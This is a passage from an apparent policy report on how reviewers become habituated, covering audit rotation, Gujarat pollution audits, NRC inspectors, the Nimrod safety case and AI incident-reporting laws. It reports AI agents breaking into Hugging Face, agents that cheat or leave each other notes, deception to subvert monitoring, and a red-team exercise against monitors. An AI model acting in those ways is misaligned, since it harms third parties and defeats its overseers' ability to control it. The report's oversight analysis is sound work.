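These results do not show that the United States could safely abolish partner rotation. The rule limited partners to five years, so the data cannot show how they would behave after fifteen. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline. Audit firms also try to limit the disruption. New partners work extra hours in their first year, although the firm typically earns a lower fee, and at large clients the successor often shadows the outgoing partner before taking over.

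Larger changes had clearer effects. Companies were more likely to correct their accounts when a new lead partner arrived together with a new reviewing partner or senior manager. Across 431 changes of audit firm, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, but PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firm's work. New firms may therefore notice more problems and make more mistakes. But companies often change auditors when they are already in trouble, so the change may not have caused either effect.

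Evidence from other countries is mixed. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied mandatory partner rotation in China using records of audit adjustments, which are changes that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments are relatively direct evidence of skepticism because they show an auditor correcting the client. In 2014, they reported that adjustments were more frequent in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last year. The first-year increase is consistent with new partners taking a fresh look at the accounts. The last-year increase suggests that partners became stricter when they knew a colleague would soon see their work.

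Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, generally after three terms of three years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. In its first year, the new firm worked about a sixth more hours and charged about a sixth less. In another study, Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that companies' accounting was most cautious in an audit firm's last term, when the firm could no longer hope for reappointment. Either greater knowledge of the client or less need to please it would produce this pattern. If the second explanation is right, a term limit helps by eventually removing the incentive to please the client, whether or not the next auditor takes a fresh look.

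### The question an auditor asks

Familiarity does not always make people more trusting. In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey describe an experiment in which anonymous pairs played an auditor and a manager over a computer network. The manager chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could make true or false claims to the auditor. The auditor then chose a cheap or an expensive audit. The cheap audit was the better choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worse choice if the manager had reported aggressively.

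Posner (2015) describes a study in which some auditors stayed with one manager while others rotated. Half of the auditors judged how honest the manager was, and the other half judged how dishonest. Among those judging honesty, auditors who stayed with one manager became too trusting, and rotation helped. Among those judging dishonesty, the auditors who rotated trusted too much. Bowlin and colleagues think that a long relationship makes people more confident in finding support for whichever possibility they are considering. An auditor who knows the manager and is looking for lies can therefore draw on experience that a newcomer lacks.

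The participants were college students competing for points, with no careers or friendships at stake. A real auditor might find it harder to stay suspicious of people she has worked with for years. The journal published a one-page correction in 2024, which is worth reading before relying on the exact figures. The researchers' practical advice is still easy to follow. According to the Isenberg School of Management, where one of them works, they suggest that newly rotated auditors try to disprove managers' claims instead of verifying them. A reviewer at an AI company could similarly start by asking how the company's account of an incident might be wrong.

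### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure it three times a year. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The audits were still nearly worthless. A plant could buy a report for about $200 to $300, often less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably didn't take any.

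For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. The two-year experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid auditors from a central fund, with a fixed fee high enough to cover the real cost of the work. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, with a 20% chance of a recheck. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

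Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard, often placing them just below the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the plants in the new system than about the plants that hired them directly. Their training and character were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come largely from the terms of the work.

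Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The rechecks were probably important too. If each report had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them would be rechecked.

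The comparison with the three-year limit suggests that who chooses and pays the reviewer can matter more than how long the reviewer stays. The limit was already in force while auditors were routinely falsifying their reports, and a plant that lost one compliant auditor could hire another. But the experiment did not vary the limit, and the auditors' reasons for falsifying reports were mainly commercial. A central fund would not necessarily help an honest reviewer who has slowly come to see a hazard as normal. Rechecks could help with both problems, since they compare the reviewer's judgment with somebody else's.

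### Inspectors who stay at one nuclear plant

The familiarity threat is a concern in nuclear regulation even though the commercial problem is mostly absent. The NRC chooses and employs the resident inspectors at American reactors, and the plants pay fees to the NRC instead of hiring inspectors themselves. But the NRC has long worried that inspectors who see the same plant staff every day could lose their objectivity.

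The NRC began stationing inspectors at reactors in 1978 and planned to move them at least every five years. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) recommended that the NRC encourage moves without requiring them, and assess objectivity in other ways. The NRC had not yet forced anyone to relocate. A move would have cost inspectors an average of $7,700 of their own money, and GAO reports that the NRC feared many would resign.

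The NRC later applied a five-year limit, but it had trouble keeping enough experienced people. In 1997 NRC staff reported that resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and that more of them had left the program in each of the previous four years. By 1998 the commission had raised the limit to seven years, citing the budget. In September 2025 the commission raised it to ten because posts were still hard to fill, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025).

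The NRC's *Benchmarking* counts 119 resident inspectors at 57 sites. If each served a full term, a five-year limit would require hiring about 24 replacements a year, and a ten-year limit would require about 12.

The limit doubled mainly because of money and staffing. The commissioners knew what they were giving up, so this is not quite threshold drift. The staff also argued in 2025 that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The Inspector General had criticized the NRC on a separate point, for keeping a strict seven-year limit in one set of instructions while allowing exceptions in another. Such inconsistency can create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

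The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets out some of the other safeguards. Managers must assess each inspector's objectivity every year, for example by asking whether the inspector independently checks what the plant's staff say. Objectivity means freedom from "both partiality and antagonism," so an inspector who has become hostile to the plant would fail too. Inspectors must also spend at least one week a year at another site, which gives them something to compare their own plant with. In 2025, the year it extended the tours, the NRC gave itself its worst rating for this kind of outside experience. It again cited the government shutdown and expected to recover in 2026.

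The same manual requires managers to ensure that inspectors do not "track or trend minor issues," which could make the drawbacks of rotation worse. The plant keeps its own records, but an inspector's sense that small faults are becoming more common may exist only in memory and be lost when the inspector leaves. A handover can preserve some of this knowledge, and the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) normally allows about three months for one at sites that process nuclear fuel.

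Some agencies don't limit how long inspectors stay at a site. Most of the Energy Department's facility representatives stay at one site for their whole career, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, dropped its limit in 2022 to keep posts filled. The NRC found that none of the agencies it looked at was concerned about objectivity. This is weak evidence that familiarity is harmless, since an agency that isn't looking for a loss of skepticism is unlikely to find one. A better test would compare how many problems inspectors find in their second year at a site with how many they find in their ninth.

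### How few people can review frontier AI

AI developers choose most of their outside reviewers, as the factories in Gujarat did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits for the most capable models. Auditors would test a developer's safety claims against non-public evidence such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

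The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second requires more access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit a company at the third or fourth level.

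To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a developer cannot shop for a lenient one. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. The researchers also want urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit. A body modeled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution measurements.

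The safeguards in the proposal's executive summary do not include a limit on how long an auditor may serve one developer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does not set one either, although it requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

A strict limit would be hard to meet because there are so few reviewers. METR, Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangerous behavior, but only three people investigated the Hugging Face intrusion for METR. Brundage and colleagues list growing the auditing profession as one of the four main challenges for their proposal. A single organization may lack some of the necessary expertise, so they suggest that large professional firms work with AI specialists. They also warn that requiring more audits than reviewers can properly perform would encourage them to cut corners.

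The paper has some authors at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might win business under such a system. That gives them a financial interest in the proposal, but they also know the practical obstacles better than most people.

Waiting periods could reduce the supply of reviewers further, because many qualified people have worked for the developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. A two-year wait for everyone with such a background might have prevented some early AI evaluations. A narrower rule could bar people only from reviewing their former employer.

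AI developers also control access to the evidence reviewers need, which the factories in Gujarat did not. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney without much help from its owner, but an AI reviewer needs the developer's models and logs. METR took no fee from OpenAI but still worried about future invitations. Paying AI reviewers from a central fund would therefore leave them dependent on developers unless they also had a legal right of access. A draft bill in Congress comes closer to providing that right, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

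### Could AI reviewers take turns?

With enough cooperation, even a few teams could rotate among developers. Suppose four developers each need one full-time review team, and only four qualified teams exist. If every team moved to the next developer each year, each team would spend three years away from a developer before returning.

The main drawback of replacing reviewers would be the time new ones spend learning. A team that needs three months to understand a company's systems would spend a quarter of a one-year term learning them, an eighth of a two-year term, or a twentieth of a five-year term. This learning seems important, since METR's understanding of the intrusion changed greatly during its last visit to OpenAI. But developers replace their models every few months, so some of what a reviewer knows soon becomes obsolete anyway. Five years, the term for American audit partners, would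 be a very long time to review one AI developer.

The developers would probably object to this, since each team would eventually learn the secrets of all four. Many AI safety researchers also know one another and use similar tests, so a new team could arrive with the same idea of what counts as normal misbehavior as the last one. And newcomers can adopt an organization's view of a hazard once somebody explains the reasoning, as Vaughan observed at NASA.

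Rotating people within each reviewing organization seems more practical for now. Every two years, METR could change who leads its work on a developer while keeping the rest of the team, much as American audit firms rotate partners. The new leader could read a sample of incidents and write down which ones seem alarming before learning how the team had classified them. This would record any large disagreement before the new leader got used to the team's standards.

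A second organization could also repeat a random sample of each review. This would take less capacity than replacing the first organization, and the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to expect that reviewers would be more careful if they knew their work might be rechecked. The sample would have to include cases that the first organization dismissed as harmless, because a habituated reviewer is most likely to get those wrong.

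## How can one tell a working safety check from a ritual?

A safety check can stay in place for years after it has stopped protecting anyone, and its paperwork may look the same throughout. Better evidence comes from asking whether the check has ever changed a decision, whether it catches faults planted on purpose, whether the people who carry it out lose anything by being wrong, and whether anyone would notice if it disappeared. By these tests, AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards are more than rituals, though nobody has tested them very hard. Outsiders know too little about the companies' internal safety committees to judge them.

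### How a check decays

A company without accidents may be safe or lucky, so people often accept evidence of safety activity in place of evidence of safety. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, call the activity "safety work" and the actual prevention of injury the "safety of work." A risk assessment is safety work, but it prevents an injury only if somebody reads it and makes the job less dangerous as a result. A company can keep producing assessments that nobody reads.

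*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety* (Provan and Rae, 2020) gives three reasons why organizations perform safety rituals: to satisfy outsiders such as inspectors, to show themselves that they care, and to complete the forms their management systems require. Provan had come across a 26-page procedure for spraying weeds with a nontoxic product, and had met field workers who reported only the problems they couldn't hide. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that many of the safety professionals it studied at work could not state the objective of their own tasks.

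Auditing has a similar weakness. Power's *The Audit Society* describes the rapid growth of audits in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, in areas from hospitals to teaching. Auditors cannot watch all of an organization's work, so they often examine its records of how it checks itself. Managers then learn to keep good records, whether or not the work is good. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification."

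In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke studies plans for disasters that nobody knew how to handle. He calls them "fantasy documents" because they have no chance of working but reassure the public and the organization. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, describes how the US Postal Service planned who would take command after a nuclear war, and members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters. Clarke also found that electric utilities based their plans for a nuclear accident on their plans for storms, which they understood well. Guillén suspects that such plans make people less vigilant, and complains that Clarke wavers between this view and the view that they are merely useless.

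These accounts explain why organizations keep useless checks, and habituation helps explain how a useful check becomes useless. Each time people find nothing wrong, they have a little more reason to expect to find nothing next time.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refueling. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system. Manufacturers had introduced the design flaws in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

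The military was supposed to have found this danger already, because regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for each type of military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

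The report's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the work went wrong. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified." The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of BAE's reports. The defense ministry's project team later rated H73 "Tolerable."

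Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If people already believe that, writing a safety case becomes form-filling. NASA's precursor reviewers refused to count operating experience as evidence of safety for much the same reason. The Nimrod fleet also had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed nobody, which Haddon-Cave describes as normalization of deviance.

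The loss had other causes besides habituation. BAE withheld information, and according to the report's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the ministry's logistics organization was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Such claims are always hard to prove, but this one is plausible because BAE's staff had already listed the fatal hazard.

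The Nimrod's safety case was legally required and had an independent adviser and a formal sign-off, but each organization could assume that another had done the checking. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the military to write them itself, with a major role for crews and mechanics, and to call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The military kept the name "safety case", but its manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in a chapter on common pitfalls.

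### Why watchers miss rare targets

People who sincerely want to find problems may still miss them if the problems are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in images somewhat like X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 people looking for tools among other objects (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Those who couldn't change their answers missed 10% of common targets and 31% of rare ones. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 10% of the rare targets. Many people had evidently seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. But a correction key doesn't solve the problem in harder searches, according to earlier studies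 reviewed in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

Other researchers have found the effect in airport screeners and radiologists, although a 2003 study of radiologists did not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

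Most of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Suppose a fraction *p* of images contain one. An ideal observer would report a target when the image is more likely to have come from a bag with a target than from one without, by at least a factor of

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of the bags contain a target and 99 when 1% do. Requiring more evidence for rare targets therefore reduces the total number of errors, but it is a bad way to look for bombs, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor in the 1% case falls back to 1. But people cannot make this correction just by reminding themselves that the task is important, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't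 See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

Feedback can make the problem worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when researchers told people whether each answer was right. People learn that targets are rare each time they are told that "nothing there" was correct. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as targets. Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, so feedback is only part of the explanation. But engineers who investigate one alert after another and confirm that each is false get a lot of this feedback, so they may be especially likely to miss a real one.

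### Planting false threats

Real threats are rare in baggage, so many airports make them seem more common. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* explains that the method also gives screeners feedback and their employer a measure of their performance. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low may have to take more training.

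Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets help, but their results differ on how. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and that they also increased false alarms. Later studies of professional baggage screeners and cytologists found that such bursts also made them better at telling targets from harmless images.

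In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Detection improved when the researchers planted extra targets, either scattered through the task or grouped together, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people mainly got better at finding the kind the researchers planted more often.

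Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram, with equal workloads. In their more realistic experiment, people shown planted targets found more simulated tumors but also raised more false alarms, so they did not recommend a clinical trial. Chen and Howe had only 13 or 14 initial readers in each condition, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

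There is fairly good evidence that planted targets make people readier to raise an alarm, but mixed evidence that they improve people's judgment. If a safety team mostly errs by missing anomalies, greater readiness may be enough, provided the team has time for the extra false alarms.

Good scores on planted images also do not show that the rest of an airport checkpoint works. In undercover tests made public in 2015, American screeners missed about 95% of mock weapons and explosives, even though the United States already used threat image projection. The testers were trying to get past the whole checkpoint, not just the person watching the X-ray screen.

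An AI developer could use the same method on its alerts. Suppose on-call staff see 100 alerts a day and one in 1,000 is serious, or about one every ten days. If managers add five realistic planted alerts a day, nearly 5% of the alerts will look serious. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the planted alerts should cover many kinds of misbehavior, because staff who have practiced only on agents that cheat could still overlook agents that leave each other notes.

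### Four practical tests

The simplest test is whether the check has ever stopped anything. Delays and design changes should count too, because people may fix a problem before the check to avoid failing it. If nobody can name even a delay after many years, the check probably isn't affecting decisions.

Planted faults test a check more directly, since the tester knows the right answer, but the tester needs to plant enough of them. A team that catches all 20 planted faults could still be missing as many as 14% of such faults, because a team with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

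It also matters whether the people who sign off stand to lose something if they are wrong. BAE and QinetiQ faced serious consequences only after an aircraft exploded, whereas in Gujarat, inspectors rechecked the pollution auditors' readings during the experiment. The penalty has to be for careless checking, such as signing an unread report, not for raising a false alarm or admitting a mistake.

Finally, one can ask whether anyone would notice if the check disappeared. The crews at the Nimrod's home base would not have noticed, since few had heard of the safety case. A manager can test this with little effort by delaying a routine safety report for two weeks and seeing who asks for it.

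### Applying the tests to AI developers

| Test | System cards | Safety frameworks | Internal safety committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it stopped anything? | Usually published too late to stop a release | Yes, occasionally | Mostly unknown |
| Does it catch planted faults? | No published test | No published test | No published test |
| Can its authors lose by being wrong? | Mainly their reputation | Mainly their reputation | Unclear |
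| Would anyone notice its removal? | Yes | Yes | Only if the company announced it |

System cards do contain unwelcome findings. Anthropic's cards supplied nearly half of METR's catalogue of agent incidents, which suggests that the cards don't exist only to reassure people. But their quality varies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 found that only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities.

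The attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was in effect an unplanned test of Anthropic's risk assessment and METR's outside review of it, and both missed the attack.

Safety frameworks have led to a few real stops, mostly at OpenAI. A company could test its framework with a planted fault by giving its decision-makers an invented evaluation result above a threshold and seeing whether they take the promised action. No developer appears to have published such an exercise. The closest example is an exercise in which METR played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, which tested the monitors but not the managers who would have to act on an alert. It was still more informative than another review of Anthropic's documents, because it revealed a specific weakness that Anthropic could fix.

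Internal committees are the hardest to assess. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays to a release. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may work well, but outsiders have almost no evidence either way. It could publish the number of releases it delays each year without revealing technical secrets.

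The Nimrod case is also a warning about OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation for each frontier training run. The people writing this documentation would usually want the run to continue, just as BAE wanted to finish its contract. Haddon-Cave endorses advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed. A developer could follow this advice by publishing how many hazards remain open and who accepted each one.

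### What a commitment made for show can do

Some safety work that looks like ritual may still be worth keeping. Rae and Provan point out that organizations could not carry on their main business without convincing others that they are doing enough about safety. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) likewise argues that auditing can add value and is not inherently harmful.

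A stronger defense of formal commitments is that outsiders can hold a company to them, whatever its original motive. xAI had published a deadline for finishing its safety policy, so critics could show that it missed the deadline. OpenAI defined Critical hacking ability in 2025, so people could check in 2026 whether it applied that definition to Astra. Even the Nimrod's safety case was useful in this way, though only after the 14 people on board had died. Because BAE had numbered the aircraft's hazards, Haddon-Cave could trace how three organizations had dealt with H73.

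This defense works only if commitments are specific enough for people to tell when they are broken, and only if someone outside the company can impose consequences for breaking them. Anthropic's promise to pause was specific enough for outsiders to object when the company withdrew it, but their objections did not restore it. Formal commitments can also do harm inside a company if, as Clarke feared, employees relax because they believe a plan exists. Managers could reduce that danger by telling employees which published safeguards nobody has tested.

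## What do laws require when an AI system misbehaves?

No law in force in the summer of 2026 clearly required OpenAI to report the warnings it received before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The main laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. The European Union's rules mainly cover models on the market, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The laws are better at making companies explain changes to their safety policies. By early December 2026, several authorities were investigating, but none appears to have fined a developer.

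A law would better guard against habituation if it had a fixed trigger, covered near misses, used an investigator the company does not choose, required trends to be published, and made it harder for a company to quietly revise its own rules.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55, they must secure these models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay," as The Next Web notes. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

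The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The deadline for a first report depends on what happened.

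| Type of incident | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code mentions near misses only as background that a company may need to include when it reports a more serious event.

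Signatories must also log and explain changes to their safety frameworks and give the AI Office the updated text. The Office would therefore notice if a company loosened a threshold, but the public might not, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to reduce risk.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers models that a company uses only for research. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, since its signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including its development. The Commission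 may have a stronger case if it concentrates on GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI also offers that model to customers.

If the exemption covers everything before release, a company could use its most dangerous model internally for years without having to report incidents to the AI Office. That would be a serious gap, because companies often test unreleased models with fewer safeguards.

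### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in yearly sales up to $600 million.

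Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
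- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify for reporting under this law without causing harm. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe.

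A large developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could include near misses, but they are confidential, and the law does not specify how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess less carefully or not at all.

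If a large developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is a good defense against quiet revision, but companies can still weaken their frameworks openly. Anthropic announced and explained its decision to drop its promise to pause, so SB 53 would not have prevented it. The duty to comply with a published framework may also encourage companies to write vaguer ones. OpenAI described its 30-minute rule for responding to alerts in a blog post, and the state could directly penalize a breach only if the rule is also in the company's framework.

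Starting in 2027, the emergency office must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The totals will be anonymous, and they could be close to zero if hardly anything qualifies. California's technology department must also recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) had advised the state to ensure it could adapt its thresholds over time. But the required review covers which models and companies the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

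California requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Developers must update anyone who uses it every month on the investigation, and must share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter. This could help when a warning does not reach a company's leaders, as happened at OpenAI.

California has no routine way to check compliance with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to answer the bill's opponents.

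### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and publish yearly reports. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition, so all three states' laws have the same gap.

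Earlier bills were broader. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. New York's legislature passed a bill with similar wording in 2025, before it was amended. Under either bill, a near miss could have required a report. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

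Regulators could compare figures from states that share a definition, but the shared definition leaves out most of the events that would show whether agents are becoming more dangerous.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

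Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. It would be clear when this requirement applied, but the approval would come too late to prevent an accident during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would address this problem more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at reactors. An evaluator who saw the June 27 alert could have questioned the decision to continue before receiving any report. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and evaluators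 who stay for years could also come to see the company's anomalies as normal.

### Britain, China and the voluntary commitments

The UK AI Security Institute often tests leading models before release. It can describe near misses that no law requires anyone to report, including those in its own tests. But it is a research body without legal powers, so it depends on companies for access and cannot make them act on its findings.

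China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to let users report problems, and to tell the government about illegal content (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, generally give network operators four hours to report a fairly serious incident. That is much shorter than any Western deadline for AI incidents, but these rules cover damage to networks and data, not a model ignoring its instructions.

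*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Companies also made promises to governments before most of these laws existed. In 2023, seven American developers promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This resembles a fixed criterion, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. In 2026, Anthropic, which had signed the Seoul commitments, dropped its own pledge to pause, and no government could penalize it for doing so.

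### How the rules compare

| Rule | Fixed trigger | Near misses | Investigator the company does not choose | Published trends | Barrier to quiet revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, mainly actual harm | Only as background to a worse incident | Yes, the AI Office | No regular count required | Log of changes goes to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes, mainly death, injury or catastrophe | Some deception only | Attorney general, for suspected violations | Yearly totals from 2027 | Public justification within 30 days |
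| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | State office and attorney general | Yearly reports | Similar to California |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Depends on the final text | Evaluators could see them | Yes, evaluators inside companies | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
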